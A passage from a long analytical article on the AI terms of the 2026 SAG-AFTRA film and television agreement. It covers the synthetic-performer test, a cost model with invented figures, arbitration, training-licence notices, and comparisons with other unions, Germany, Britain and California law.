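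A producer that loses in arbitration owes damages of unknown size, and the union's leaders expect that uncertainty to deter companies. Critics told the press that the standard is too loose to hold and that studios will test its limits, RedShark News reported. Because the standard is undefined, even a producer with a weak case has some hope of winning. The uncertainty about damages will also fade once an arbitrator has set them for one synthetic performer, because the studios' lawyers will then have a good idea of what a producer would owe for the next. If the damages are only the lost wage, much of the deterrent will disappear for every studio at once.

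### A model with invented figures

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. A producer gains from using a synthetic when

S > D + p × A

S is the saving, which is what human performers would have cost minus the cost of generating the synthetic. D is the cost of the procedure, including delay, lawyers and staff time. The chance that the producer loses the arbitration is p, and A is the damages it would then pay. The same total matters if the two sides settle, because a producer won't pay much more to settle than it expects to lose by fighting.

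The table applies this to a studio that wants to generate one shopkeeper and another that wants forty small parts across a series. The damages are based on an assumed award per part of one day's minimum wage and benefit contributions, or about $1,600. The other figures are invented.

| | One shopkeeper | Forty small parts, one negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of human performers | $4,000 | $160,000 |
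| Cost of generating the synthetics | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Saving (S) | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the procedure (D) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of losing (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Damages (A) | $1,600 | $64,000 |
| Expected cost (D + p × A) | $5,960 | $58,400 |
| Expected result for the producer | $2,960 loss | $61,600 gain |

The rules deter the first studio. The procedure alone costs more than a synthetic performer would save, so the studio would hire an actor even if it were sure of winning. The second studio would save forty times as much but negotiate only once, so it would come out $36,000 ahead even if it were certain to lose.

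That result depends on whether a producer can put forty parts into one notice, which is unclear from the Association of Talent Agents' extracts. If the union could insist on separate talks for each part, the procedure would cost 40 × $5,000, or $200,000, and the studio would hire actors. If it couldn't, only larger damages would deter the studio. The studio would break even only if an award reached about $167,000, or 2.6 times the wage and contributions for each part. The agreement allows an arbitrator to award that much but does not require it.

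Cheaper generation has a limited effect because a studio can never save more than the human performers would have cost. Even if generation were free, the saving on the shopkeeper would rise only to $4,000, still less than $5,960. For the forty parts, free generation would raise the saving to $160,000 and the break-even award to more than three and a half times the wage and contributions.

A cheaper procedure would weaken the deterrent more. The first studio will need lawyers to work out every step, but later studios may have a standard form. If the procedure's cost fell to $1,000, the expected cost of the synthetic shopkeeper would fall to $1,960, and a studio would save money by using it.

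Better AI could also make the test harder to pass. Replicas improve along with synthetics, and if the difference between them shrinks, it becomes harder for a producer to show that a synthetic adds anything. The producer's chance of losing should then rise. In the example of the forty parts, though, this doesn't help the union unless the damages also rise.

The model leaves out how audiences, film-makers and the unions would react. In May 2026 Amazon MGM approved *Punky Duck*, an animated series made with the help of AI. Hindustan Times reported that its director abandoned the project two days later, after receiving death threats. Jackson Lewis advises employers to consider how their decisions on AI may affect future bargaining. Anger over an AI-generated shopkeeper could easily cost a large studio more than an arbitrator would award for one day's work. A small company set up to make a single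 film faces less risk, since it may not exist when the next contract is due.

### How an arbitrator would read the phrase

The parties left "significant additional value" undefined, so the first arbitrator to hear a case will have to decide what it means. US labour arbitrators generally start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in the context of the whole contract. If the words allow more than one reading, arbitrators usually turn to bargaining history (the proposals the parties exchanged and what they said about them) and past practice (how both sides have knowingly applied the term over time).

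In ordinary English, "significant" rules out trivial improvements and "additional" calls for a comparison, but "value" is less precise. A studio could argue that the publicity around an AI star would bring people into cinemas. The union would find this harder to dismiss than a lower wage bill, because publicity benefits the film itself. But the union could reply that a replica also attracts publicity, as the digital Val Kilmer did for *As Deep as the Grave*.

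The union could also point to the clause's purpose. In the Association of Talent Agents' extracts, the parties reaffirm the "central role of human performance" and acknowledge that synthetics could affect employment under the contract. An arbitrator who gave weight to that passage would probably look for a reason in the story to use a synthetic, such as a character who is a machine.

Bargaining history may help the studios more on damages than on the test. Arbitrators are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that gives a party what it failed to win in negotiations. If the union proposed the "Tilly tax" and then dropped it, a studio could argue that an arbitrator should not bring it back as the usual award. The union would answer that the parties agreed instead to a clause that allows awards of more than the wage.

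The union leaders' public remarks would be weaker evidence. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP, in the interview that TAG24 published, that the contract allows synthetics under "unusual circumstances". That shows how one side understood the deal, but it would be better evidence if notes of the talks showed that he had told the studios the same thing and they had not objected.

There is hardly any past practice to go by, because the studios describe their use of synthetics as hypothetical. SAG-AFTRA told members in its bulletin *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) that a company has to give notice when it "wants to use" a synthetic. This suggests that the union always expected notice before a synthetic was used, but it does not prove that the studios agreed.

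The first few deals will therefore matter a lot. If the union accepts payments from three studios for generated shopkeepers, a fourth could cite those deals as evidence that convenience is a good enough reason to use one. Unions and employers often guard against this by agreeing that neither side may cite a settlement in a later case.

The losing side would find it hard to overturn an award. In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that courts should enforce a labour arbitrator's award as long as it is based on the contract, even if the judges would have read the contract differently. Later arbitrators don't have to follow an earlier award, but they usually take it seriously when the same parties dispute the same clause.

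The union has the stronger interpretation for ordinary human roles and should win most disputes about them. It is much less clear that the union would win enough money to deter other producers.

### Synthetics that nobody reports

This assumes that the producer gives notice. A producer that doesn't avoids the cost of the procedure and pays damages only if the union finds out. Suppose that, in the shopkeeper example, the union has a 10% chance of finding out and the arbitrator would award $16,000, ten times the wage and contributions. The expected cost of hiding the synthetic performer is then $1,600, compared with $5,960 for the studio that follows the rules. The award would have to reach $30,000, almost nineteen times the wage and contributions, to cancel out the $3,000 saving.

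These figures are also invented, but they show why an arbitrator should treat a producer that conceals much more severely than one that makes an honest case and loses. If the awards are similar, the rules mostly penalise the producers that obey them.

The union's best sources would probably be people on the production. An actor who plays a scene opposite an empty space will wonder who is going to fill it, and the editors and effects artists will know. But many of these people belong to other unions or have signed confidentiality agreements, and all of them want to be hired again. The union could also compare the speaking parts in a finished film with the performers for whom the producer paid pension and health contributions. If a character such as a shopkeeper had ten lines but no contributions had been paid for a performer in that part, the union would have reason to ask for an explanation.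 This check would be less useful for unnamed characters who don't speak, such as passers-by.

Detection software is designed mainly to find copies of an existing original, but a synthetic doesn't match any recognisable person. Diario Libre's *Hollywood exige frenar la clonación de actores con IA* (2026) described one such tool, Trace ID from the technology company Vermillio, which looks for uses of protected voices, images and works. Other software estimates whether footage came from an AI system, but a positive result would prove little, because a film could have AI-generated weather and buildings while humans play every part. Studios now use AI widely. Netflix said in July 2026 that it had used AI in about 300 titles that year, according to Hindustan Times.

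Actors may notice when an AI-generated performance copies their work. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη παίρνει τη θέση των ηθοποιών*, a Newsbeast article that retells a Business Insider report, includes an actor's account of finding an AI remake of her own micro-drama on MoboReels, the app that had released the original. MoboReels is not known to be bound by the agreement. The AI character looked younger and had longer hair, but it copied her movements and sounded strikingly like her. If a synthetic performer does not draw visibly on anyone's performance, no actor could notice it in this way.

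Studios also have reasons to say little about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood's open secret* (2026) examined about 250 film job postings that seven studios still had online in late June and found that around 30 appeared to be connected to AI. Yoland Yan, whose company ComfyUI helps studios manage AI tools, said that plenty of them hire for AI "but never talk about it in public". The newspaper attributed this silence partly to fear of a backlash from consumers and unions. That fear discourages studios from using synthetics openly, but also gives those that use them a reason to hide it.

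State disclosure laws help only with advertisements. Early in 2026, SAG-AFTRA's magazine reported that New York had enacted a law requiring advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, and that the union's secretary-treasurer had testified for a similar bill in California. By November, Crabtree-Ireland was citing laws in both states, according to Diario Libre. Neither law, as he described them, would require a studio to label an AI-generated shopkeeper in a film. A labelling law for films would give the union a second source of information, independent of the contract.

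### What AI can perform in 2026

Producers will have little reason to test the clause if synthetics can't act, but that limit is disappearing for short shots. The Hindustan Times article describes a ten-second clip of British police arresting Norwood, which its writer made with the help of Norwood's creator, Eline Van der Velden. He had never directed before, and the clip took four minutes to generate. Van der Velden said that filming it on location would have taken half a day, though a professional version would have needed more attempts.

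At that speed, a two-minute scene made of twelve such clips would take 48 minutes to generate once, or eight hours if each clip needed ten attempts. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle. It is harder to choose among the attempts and to match the character's face, voice and mood from one clip to the next.

Emarat Al Youm's *صراع البطولة في هوليوود.. الإنسان في مواجهة الشخصية الرقمية* (2026), an overview from the end of October, identified a similar difficulty. Besides a convincing face, a convincing performance needs rhythm, natural responses to the other actors and emotions that develop over the whole film. The film-maker Jeff Most, who favours AI for visual effects and for cutting costs, told Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, that screen acting "lives in the eyes" and that digital actors can't replicate it.

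These are opinions, and AI video is improving quickly enough to make some of them out of date soon. Companies are already releasing whole series with AI-generated characters, such as the micro-drama remakes. But those companies had human performances to copy, and copying a performance is easier than inventing one.

The current limits protect leading actors more than anyone else. A lead has to hold an audience's attention for two hours, and a famous one also sells tickets, so losing those sales would reduce any saving from using AI. A shopkeeper with ten lines needs to be convincing for perhaps half a minute. Pierrepont likewise suggested that lower-budget productions might want to replace some background or supporting roles with AI characters, which don't need salaries, travel or insurance against illness. In the model, the rules also deter replacement least when the parts are small and numerous.

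### The record since July 2026

No notice, grievance or award under the new test appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the test is working, because labour arbitration is usually private and the union and a studio may have agreed to keep any talks confidential. Most films that started shooting after 1 July have also not come out yet, so few people outside the productions could have noticed an unreported synthetic performer.

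The best-known production with an AI-generated lead is *Misaligned*, starring Tilly Norwood. *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’* (Stein, 2026) reported the project on 6 July, five days after the contract took effect. The film's producer, Particle6, is not known to be bound by the agreement. No company that is bound appears to have announced a film or series with a synthetic performer in the lead.

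*Misaligned* would have been an unusually good test case. Norwood plays an AI being with "no real body" and "no childhood", Pierrepont reported, which fits Crabtree-Ireland's example of a synthetic character. A studio bound by the contract could have argued that casting an AI in the part was the point of the film. The union could still have asked why the studio could not use a replica of an actor, but it would have had a weaker argument than with the shopkeeper.

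*As Deep as the Grave* also has an AI-generated performance in an important role, but the test does not apply because the figure is a replica of Kilmer. According to Emarat Al Youm, he had joined the project but was too ill to film his scenes. His family agreed to the digital version, and his estate is being paid.

Large companies have acknowledged using AI mostly for places and events. Netflix's first use of generative AI in a production was a collapsing building in the series *The Eternaut*. Its documentary series *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, including historical battles, which Netflix's co-chief Ted Sarandos said took half the time and half the money of the alternatives. The contract may not cover that series, but a studio could use the same method to generate a battle, including the soldiers, for a scripted drama. Because the contract is unclear about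 whether the test protects extras, the first dispute could well be about a generated crowd.

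## What performers get when their work trains AI

The rules on replicas and synthetics apply when a producer puts a figure on screen, but training happens earlier. A company feeds an AI video model a huge number of clips, and the model's settings are adjusted until it can produce similar footage, including the way a face changes when someone hears bad news. The model can then generate a shopkeeper whose expressions derive from thousands of performances but who looks like none of the performers. The shopkeeper is not a replica of any actor, so the rules on consent do not apply, and no actor can show which part of the shopkeeper came from their work.

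### The 2023 promise to meet

In 2023 the producers agreed to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for training. According to SAG-AFTRA's memorandum, this promise covered footage and sound used to train a generative AI system "for the purpose of creating Synthetic Performers" for new productions.

This was broad in some ways. It covered recordings made under earlier contracts, including the studios' old films. It did not depend on a licence or a sale, so it would have covered a model that a studio trained for itself. But a company that trained a general video generator, which can make landscapes and car chases as well as people, could say that synthetic performers were not its purpose.

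The larger problem was that producers did not have to tell the union when they trained AI, so the union could ask for a meeting about payment without knowing whether any studio had used a film. The promise also ran only for the term of the 2023 agreement. Unions and employers often renew such clauses with new dates, but the published extracts from the 2026 summary do not mention this one.

### The 2026 clause

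The new clause gives the union some of the missing information. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must notify the union in writing if all of these are true:

- The producer grants a licence to a third party that is not affiliated with it.
- The licence provides for compensation to the producer.
- The licence covers performances in footage or sound produced under the union's film and television agreements.
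- The purpose is to train a generative AI system that is "public-facing" and "commercially-available".

If the union then asks for a meeting and accepts appropriate confidentiality agreements, the producer must discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 films to an AI company for $50 million, and the company sells its video generator to the public. The studio has to write to the union, which can ask for a meeting and propose that performers receive a share, but the studio can refuse. The clause gives the union no veto and sets no payment. It requires the studio only to "discuss" the licence, whereas the rules on synthetics require producers to bargain. Individual actors have no right to be told about the licence, and the confidentiality agreement might stop the union from telling them which films it covers.

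The summary also gives no deadline for the notice. Because the duty arises when a producer "grants" a licence, a studio could probably sign first and give notice afterwards. By then the price would be fixed and the AI company might already have the films. One actor's work is hard to remove from a model that has finished training, whereas an actor's replica can be left unused while the two sides argue about it.

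Even a generous share might not come to much for each performer. If the 1,000 films had 30 performers each and the union won 4% of the fee, the performers would divide $2 million, or about $67 for each part. To pay one day's minimum wage of $1,283 for each part, the studio would have to give them $38.5 million, or 77% of the fee. These figures are invented, apart from the wage, but they suggest why some performers care more about the right to refuse than about a royalty, since an actor could lose many days' work to the model.

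### Training that the clause does not cover

This clause doesn't require a studio to notify the union when it trains its own model, because the studio grants no licence. The studio can also give its films to a sister company without notice, because the clause covers only "non-affiliated" licensees. This matters most for studios whose owners develop AI, such as Amazon and Apple. Both have studios on the list of companies in the directors' memorandum published by AMPTP (2026).

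There is a reasonable case for treating outside licences differently. If a studio bound by the agreement uses its own model to generate a shopkeeper, the rules on synthetics still apply when the shopkeeper appears in a film. If the studio sells the same training material to a company with a public product, anyone can generate the shopkeeper, including film-makers who have no contract with the union. The clause therefore requires notice of the training most likely to benefit employers the union has no contract with. But a studio could also use its own model to replace performers in work that the rules on synthetics may not protect, such as crowd scenes.

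The union can also use its twice-yearly meetings with each producer to ask whether that producer has trained its own AI model, and on what material. But the union has to ask the right questions, and the meetings do not commit the producer to discuss payment.

The condition on compensation is also open to argument. If a studio let an AI company train on its films in return for free software, the union could fairly call the software compensation, since it has value. A studio that received nothing would owe no notice. It is also unclear whether the clause covers older films. The 2023 promise expressly included recordings made under "any predecessor Agreement", but the 2026 summary refers only to work produced under the two current agreements, which it names. The union could reply that these are the same agreements, renewed every few years. If the studios' narrower reading won, the clause would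 not cover most of what they have to sell.

The largest omission is unlicensed training. An AI company that copies films from the internet makes no deal with a studio, so the studio has nothing to report. Contracts between unions and studios can do little about this. In April 2024 the Directors Guild of America published statements from the leaders of the two writers' unions supporting a bill to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Congress did not pass the bill that session.

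### Two studio deals

Directors UK, which represents British screen directors, wrote in February 2025 that very few film and television companies had licensed work to AI companies, although quite a few news publishers had. Two of the best-known Hollywood deals show how easily an agreement can fall outside the clause.

Lionsgate and Runway announced their partnership in September 2024 and described a model customised to Lionsgate's film and television library, which would help the studio's own film-makers. A model reserved for one studio is not public-facing, so a deal on those terms would require no notice to the union even if signed today. Lionsgate would have to send the union a letter about the extension reported in June 2026 if it let Runway use the films to improve the tools Runway sells to everyone, received compensation for this, and granted the licence after the clause took effect.

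Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, licensed characters but excluded performers' likenesses and voices. It was to let users of the video generator Sora make short clips with more than 200 characters. Permission to generate a character such as Elsa does not include permission to train on the performances in *Frozen*. The clause would apply to a deal like this only if the deal also allowed training on covered performances, and Disney announced this one more than six months before the actors' contract began.

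### What the writers and directors obtained

The AMPTP had agreed to almost the same clause with the writers a month before it settled with the actors. The 4 April memorandum (WGA, 2026) requires a company to give written notice when it grants an unaffiliated third party a paid licence to train a public-facing, commercially available system on "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar writing. The guild can ask for a meeting, again subject to confidentiality, to discuss the licence and "remuneration, if any".

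*Know Your Rights*, a WGA guide for members, says the duty covers licences of scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts". This is broader than the clause's literal wording, since a finished film is not a script. If the guild's reading is right, a single licence of a studio's film library would require the studio to notify both unions.

The writers also have two written protections that the actors' published terms lack. One, from 2023, reserves the guild's right to argue that its contract or other law already prohibits training on writers' work. SAG-AFTRA told its members that it had kept the same right, "although it will not be expressly referenced in the contract". The omission matters more now because a studio could argue that the actors' union, by accepting notice of licences, accepted that studios may grant them. The writers could answer by citing their contract, but the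 actors would have to rely on general principles.

The writers' other protection concerns the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on collective bargaining in private companies. Their AI clause does not waive the guild's rights under that Act, including the right to seek information it needs to enforce the contract's AI article. The 2026 memorandum extends this wording, which also preserves the companies' rights, to the new duty on licences. If a company sent only a one-line notice, the guild could demand more, and the company could not reply that the guild had bargained away that right. The actors may be able to do the same, because a union generally keeps such rights under US law unless it clearly gives them up, but the writers' explicit wording spares them from having to argue this.

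The directors' contract has a similar rule on licences. Studios must tell the DGA when they license a director's work for training generative AI, the Miami Herald reported. According to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, the studios also agreed to "bargain" over any pay that might be due. A duty to bargain would be stronger than a duty to discuss pay, but the article describes the term as consistent with the actors' and writers' deals, so "bargain" may be loose wording.

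The directors' distinctive gains concern AI footage. DGA (2026) announced that directors would control AI-generated footage and that employers would fund a programme to improve members' AI skills. It also said that the deal reaffirmed a 2023 rule that its members' work must be done by a person. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarises the new rule on control as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

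Such a rule helps directors more than it would help actors. Somebody still has to decide how a generated street scene should look, so a director keeps a job on it, but nobody has to act in it. The actors instead got detailed rules on replicas and the test for synthetics, which limit what a studio may put on screen but not what it may use for training.

### Whether notice was enough

SAG-AFTRA members had wanted a ban on training AI with their work since at least 2023. A question in the union's FAQs that year asked why it had not secured one and added, "This is what many of us wanted." SAG-AFTRA replied that it could not have won an outright ban in that round of bargaining. It said that none of the three unions had obtained a ban or a right of express consent, and that the courts and the US Copyright Office were still examining the law. The union promised to return to the subject if they found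 that training requires consent.

The same document acknowledges the studios' strongest point: the employer legally owns all the material created from a performer's work on a film. To the studios, a training licence is a sale of their own property, much like selling a film to an airline. But ownership does not settle who should share in the money. The studios also own the films they put on streaming services, and they pay residuals on them because the unions bargained for it. The union's FAQs describe residuals and the rules on reusing clips as negotiated exceptions to the studios' rights as owners, and a share of training fees would be another.

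The union's 2025 commercials contract has a stronger rule. Advertisers and agencies need the union's consent before they let a third party use commercials to train AI, according to No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*. Crabtree-Ireland called this the first contractual limit of its kind that the union had won. Because the union can refuse consent, it can name a price. A year later it agreed that the studios would only have to give notice, perhaps because they had more to lose, since a film library is one of a studio's main assets and an old commercial is worth little to its advertiser.

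Directors had also hoped to be paid. IBTimes UK's *Christopher Nolan Warns AI Is Creating a 'Creative Nightmare' for Copyright*, relying on a Reddit post about a Deadline report, said that Nolan wanted "clear pathways" from training licences to direct compensation for directors. None of the published accounts of the three deals includes a set payment. All three unions ended up with much the same duty, which suggests that the AMPTP had decided how much it would concede.

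The case for accepting notice is that the union would otherwise have had to set a price while knowing little about the market. It should learn from each notice who is buying, and the meetings may reveal what buyers pay, which would help it propose a formula in 2030. The drawback of waiting is that a model trained in 2027 will already have been trained on the performance, whereas a performer underpaid for a replica that year can negotiate better terms for the next use. A royalty won in 2030 might apply only to later licences, and the most valuable libraries could have been sold by then.

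### How copyright law affects the bargaining

AI companies argue that training is "fair use", an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this argument in cases where authors had sued Anthropic and Meta over training on their books. Both rulings depended on the facts of the case, and the judge in the Meta case wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. The film studios Disney and Universal also sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. In August 2026 AI Magazine (2026) described AI companies as still facing costly lawsuits from copyright holders over their training data.

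Performers mostly have no direct role in these cases because the studios own the copyright in the films, but they have a stake in the studios winning. If AI companies need permission to train on films, they will have to buy licences, and the studios will have to notify the union, which can ask for a share. If training on films is fair use, an AI company that can get copies has little reason to pay a studio for a licence. The studio would then have no licence to report, and performers would have nothing to discuss under the 2026 clause.

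## How much of the industry the agreement binds

The 2026 agreement requires studios that have signed it to notify the union when they want to put an AI-generated character, such as a shopkeeper, in a human role, but companies that have not signed can do this without telling anyone. How much the AI rules help performers therefore depends partly on who signs, and partly on what other contracts and the law provide when a company doesn't.

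### Who has signed and who hasn't

The AMPTP signs the agreement for the major studios and streaming services. Independent producers sign with the union directly, usually for one film at a time, and those with small budgets can use cheaper versions of the contract. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* lists daily minimums of $257, $449 and $834 for the three low-budget tiers, compared with $1,283 under the full contract. It also refers low-budget film-makers to the union's general rules for AI.

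The smallest films have little to gain from using a synthetic performer on union terms. An actor paid $257 a day costs about $314 with pension and health contributions, which is probably less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. A film-maker who wants a generated cast at that budget is more likely to work without a union contract.

Independent producers sign with SAG-AFTRA mainly because they want to hire its members. The union's Global Rule One forbids members to work anywhere in the world for an employer that has no contract with the union, so a French producer who wants an American star normally has to sign a contract for that film. But the rule puts no pressure on a company that generates its whole cast with AI, because it doesn't need to hire members.

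Particle6, the London company behind the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, is the best-known example of a company making synthetic performers outside the agreement. Non-union productions with human casts are also outside it, and their performers have only the protections they can negotiate and those the law provides.

Some AI companies do sign agreements with SAG-AFTRA. Stuetzle and Bischoff (2025) note in *From Hollywood to Germany* that the union has made a separate agreement with an AI voice company. A business that licenses real actors' voices needs actors, so the union has something to offer it.

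The agreement also does not cover most foreign productions with local casts, even when an American company that has signed it pays for them. It governs a producer's own productions, so a signatory such as a streaming service can generally buy or license a finished film from an outside company without having to show that the film's synthetic performers bring "significant additional value".

### Micro-dramas

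Micro-dramas are series made for phones, with vertical episodes of a minute or two. They are cheap to make and use short shots, so they suit current AI video tools.

SAG-AFTRA has a separate contract for micro-drama serials. World Screen's *SAG-AFTRA Sets Verticals Agreement for Micro-Dramas* reported that it covers productions under $300,000. The contract sets minimum day rates, requires pension and health contributions and limits the reuse of performances, according to *SAG AFTRA Releases Vertical Series Agreement for Microdrama Productions* (James, 2026). It binds only producers who choose to sign it.

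The union has the right to ask for talks on micro-dramas made by AMPTP companies. Until talks produce new terms, these productions come under an existing supplement for low-budget online productions, according to the Association of Talent Agents. Pay is negotiable under that supplement, and many of the usual terms don't apply. A small company that signs the union's own contract therefore has to pay a minimum day rate, while a major studio making the same kind of serial can negotiate pay.

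Some of the agreement's terms don't apply to micro-dramas, and it is unclear whether the rules on synthetic performers are among them. If they are, a studio could generate a micro-drama's entire cast without notifying the union.

### Animation, video games and commercials

SAG-AFTRA bargains separately for other kinds of work, and some of those contracts have stronger AI terms than the one for film and television.

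Members ratified a new television animation agreement on 29 October 2026, with more than 94% in favour. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that the agreement runs until 30 June 2030, like the film and television agreement. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that the agreement adopts the AI improvements from that year's live-action deals and keeps the terms written for animation.

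Those terms date from the previous animation contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), a bulletin for members, lists language recognising that "voice actors" includes only humans. Justine Bateman had wanted a similar definition for film actors. But the animation contract also lets producers create synthetic voices if they notify the union and bargain with it, so the definition has not kept synthetic voices out.

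The duty to notify is broader in animation than in film. SAG-AFTRA's *TV Animation A.I. Protections* explains that it applies to any synthetic voice, whether or not the character is human. It therefore covers a cartoon badger with a generated voice, although the film rules on synthetics don't cover a talking badger. The broader duty makes sense because human actors voice cartoon animals.

Two other animation terms cover situations that the film contract does not. A producer that puts a performer's name in a prompt needs that performer's consent, even if the prompt names no facial feature. The protection for digital replicas also extends beyond an actor's natural voice, so an actor who voices a squeaky cartoon mouse can object to a copy of the mouse's voice.

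It is less clear how the older terms fit with the new test. The film test applies to human roles, so a producer might have to bargain over an AI-generated character such as a badger without having to show that it adds significant value.

Under the video game contract, which members ratified in July 2025 after a long strike, game companies pay for an AI-generated voice by the line. A line is roughly ten words, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an outline by the law firm FKKS. In film, pay for a replica depends on the producer's estimate of how many days the actor would have needed, which is much harder for the actor to check than a line count.

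Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The published film terms don't require such a report. It would be useful to film actors, who may not know that a producer has used a replica until the film comes out.

Games raise a further problem because a character can produce new dialogue during play. An actor might consent to a replica reading a finished script but not to one that answers whatever a player types. The consent form must therefore specify whether the company will use the replica to produce new dialogue during play, and whether the replica will say profanities or racial slurs.

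The commercials contract sets the highest price for using AI. When an advertiser uses a replica for a performance the actor would otherwise have given in person, it owes at least 1.5 times the normal session fee for each commercial. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) adds that the actor also gets the usual fees for running the advertisement and for keeping it available. SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers agreed that nobody may use "digital doubles" to evade the contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), so an advertiser can't avoid these terms by borrowing a replica from a film.

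The contract also uses the 1.5 multiple to calculate pension and health contributions when a synthetic performer replaces a human. But if every performer in a commercial is synthetic, the advertiser and the union instead negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any" (DLA Piper, 2025). An advertiser could therefore owe nothing after replacing all three actors in a commercial, even though replacing only one would have required a set contribution. A film version of the "Tilly tax" would have needed a better rule for all-synthetic casts, since the union most wants to deter companies that generate them.

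The commercials contract ends on 31 March 2028 and the video game contract on 31 October 2028. The union can therefore bargain over AI twice before the film agreement expires in 2030, and strike if necessary. Better terms in either contract would give the union a model for the next film talks, but would not bind the film studios.

### Germany

German actors have had an AI agreement since 1 March 2025. The actors' union BFFS and the service workers' union ver.di negotiated it with the Produktionsallianz, an association of about 375 producers. Like the American agreement, it binds only the companies and actors that the unions' collective agreement covers.

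A producer needs the performer's consent to create or use a digital replica, whether the performer took part in a scan or the producer built the replica from existing recordings. Hollywood performers did not get clear protection against replicas made without a scan until 2026.

The German consent rule is looser in other ways. The producer can include the consent in the general cast contract, without the separate signature that the American agreement requires. A performer may not refuse in bad faith when the producer wants a replica for a dangerous scene. If a performer is injured, the producer can finish the role with a replica without asking, as long as the replica doesn't do significantly more than the performer had agreed to.

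The rules are stricter when a producer wants to use the replica in another production. The performer must agree in a separate written contract that identifies the production and the role and sets a separate fee. A producer can include a sequel in the original contract only if it has already hired the performer for the sequel. In general, the producer must hire the performer again to use the replica, unless the performer is ill, busy or dead, or the two sides make an individual deal.

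Producers pay performers for a replica according to "fictitious shooting days", the number of days the performers would have needed to play the scenes themselves. The American formula works the same way, but the German text gives the producer a criterion for estimating that number, the timed length of the scene in the script. Stuetzle and Bischoff report that producers would prefer to pay by the replica's screen time in the finished film, and the parties are keeping the question under review. If an editor cut a scene from three minutes in the script to forty seconds, the actor would earn much less under payment by screen time than under payment by script length.

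The German agreement also covers replacing only part of a performer, which the American one doesn't treat separately. For example, a producer might put an actor's face on a stunt double, or give an actor who can't play the piano a virtuoso's hands.

The German agreement is much weaker on synthetic performers. The parties affirmed the value of human performance and acknowledged that AI could affect jobs, in language similar to Hollywood's 2023 agreement. But a German producer needs consent only if people who know a real performer would recognise that performer in the generated figure. The producer doesn't have to notify the unions, bargain with them or show that the figure adds anything.

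German producers also don't need consent to use AI to dub a performance into another language. BFFS wrote in *Mit uns nicht gegen uns*, published in Politik & Kultur, that AI-adjusted lip movements could help with dubbing, so it may not have pushed hard for a veto.

Germany's agreement could leave more out because German law already protects performers. Copyright law gives them rights over recordings of their work, and the constitutional right of personality protects their image and voice. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported that Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, won €4,000 in court after someone used his voice in YouTube videos without permission. The law applied whether or not that person had signed anything.

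The agreement was due to end on 30 June 2026, according to the Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025), published when it began. It is unclear whether the parties have renewed it, although CNews described it as in force that summer. In Germany, an expired collective agreement normally continues to cover existing jobs until it is replaced, but it does not cover jobs that begin later. Actors start a new job with each production, so many would soon lose the agreement's protection without a renewal.

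Netflix has separate AI terms with BFFS for the German films and series it commissions. BFFS's *Ergänzung zu den Gemeinsamen Vergütungsregeln Serie / Film* (2025) requires a separate agreement with the performer for each use of a replica, and defines a synthetic actor almost as the American contract does. But it doesn't require Netflix to notify BFFS about synthetic actors or bargain over them, so Netflix doesn't have to justify using one in a German series as it would in an American one.

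The performers also give Netflix any consent it needs to use their contributions to operate and improve its generative AI systems. The document sets no payment for this. The published American terms don't include this permission, but they don't stop a studio from training its own model. The practical difference may therefore be small.

### Britain

British actors don't yet have an equivalent agreement. Their union, Equity, is negotiating one with Pact, the association of independent film and television producers. In December 2025 Equity asked members whether they would press for adequate AI protections by refusing to let producers scan them on set. In a ballot of over 7,000 performers, more than 99% of those who voted said yes, according to *Equity and Pact continue talks over AI protections for performers*. Pact then improved its offer, and the two sides agreed to keep talking.

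The indicative ballot showed Pact how members felt, but under British law Equity would have to hold a formal one before it could call industrial action. Refusing to be scanned would also put less pressure on producers than it once would have, because they can now build a replica from ordinary footage. Actors would have to refuse consent to that as well.

Representatives of Equity, the British actors' union, attended the SAG-AFTRA talks in Los Angeles in April 2026. After the American vote in June, Equity said it would seek the same AI provisions from Pact, the British producers' trade body (The Canary, 2026). Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the American terms "a clear global minimum standard". *AI and the Creative Industries*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes Fleming as wanting to build on them in Britain. Equity and Pact don't appear to have announced a final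 agreement by early December 2026.

British performers need a contract more than German ones do, because their statutory rights cover recordings of their performances but English law gives them no general right to control their image or voice. This makes it difficult to stop an imitation that copies no recording.

An Equity agreement might not cover Particle6 either, although the company is based in London. A producer with no human cast does not need a contract with actors, whether their union is Equity or SAG-AFTRA.

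### What the law adds

California has two laws that apply whether or not a company has signed a union contract. The first, AB 2602, has been in force since January 2025 and deals with broad replica clauses in performers' contracts. A court will not enforce a clause if all of these are true:

- It allows a digital replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not include "a reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
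- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union contract that covers digital replicas.

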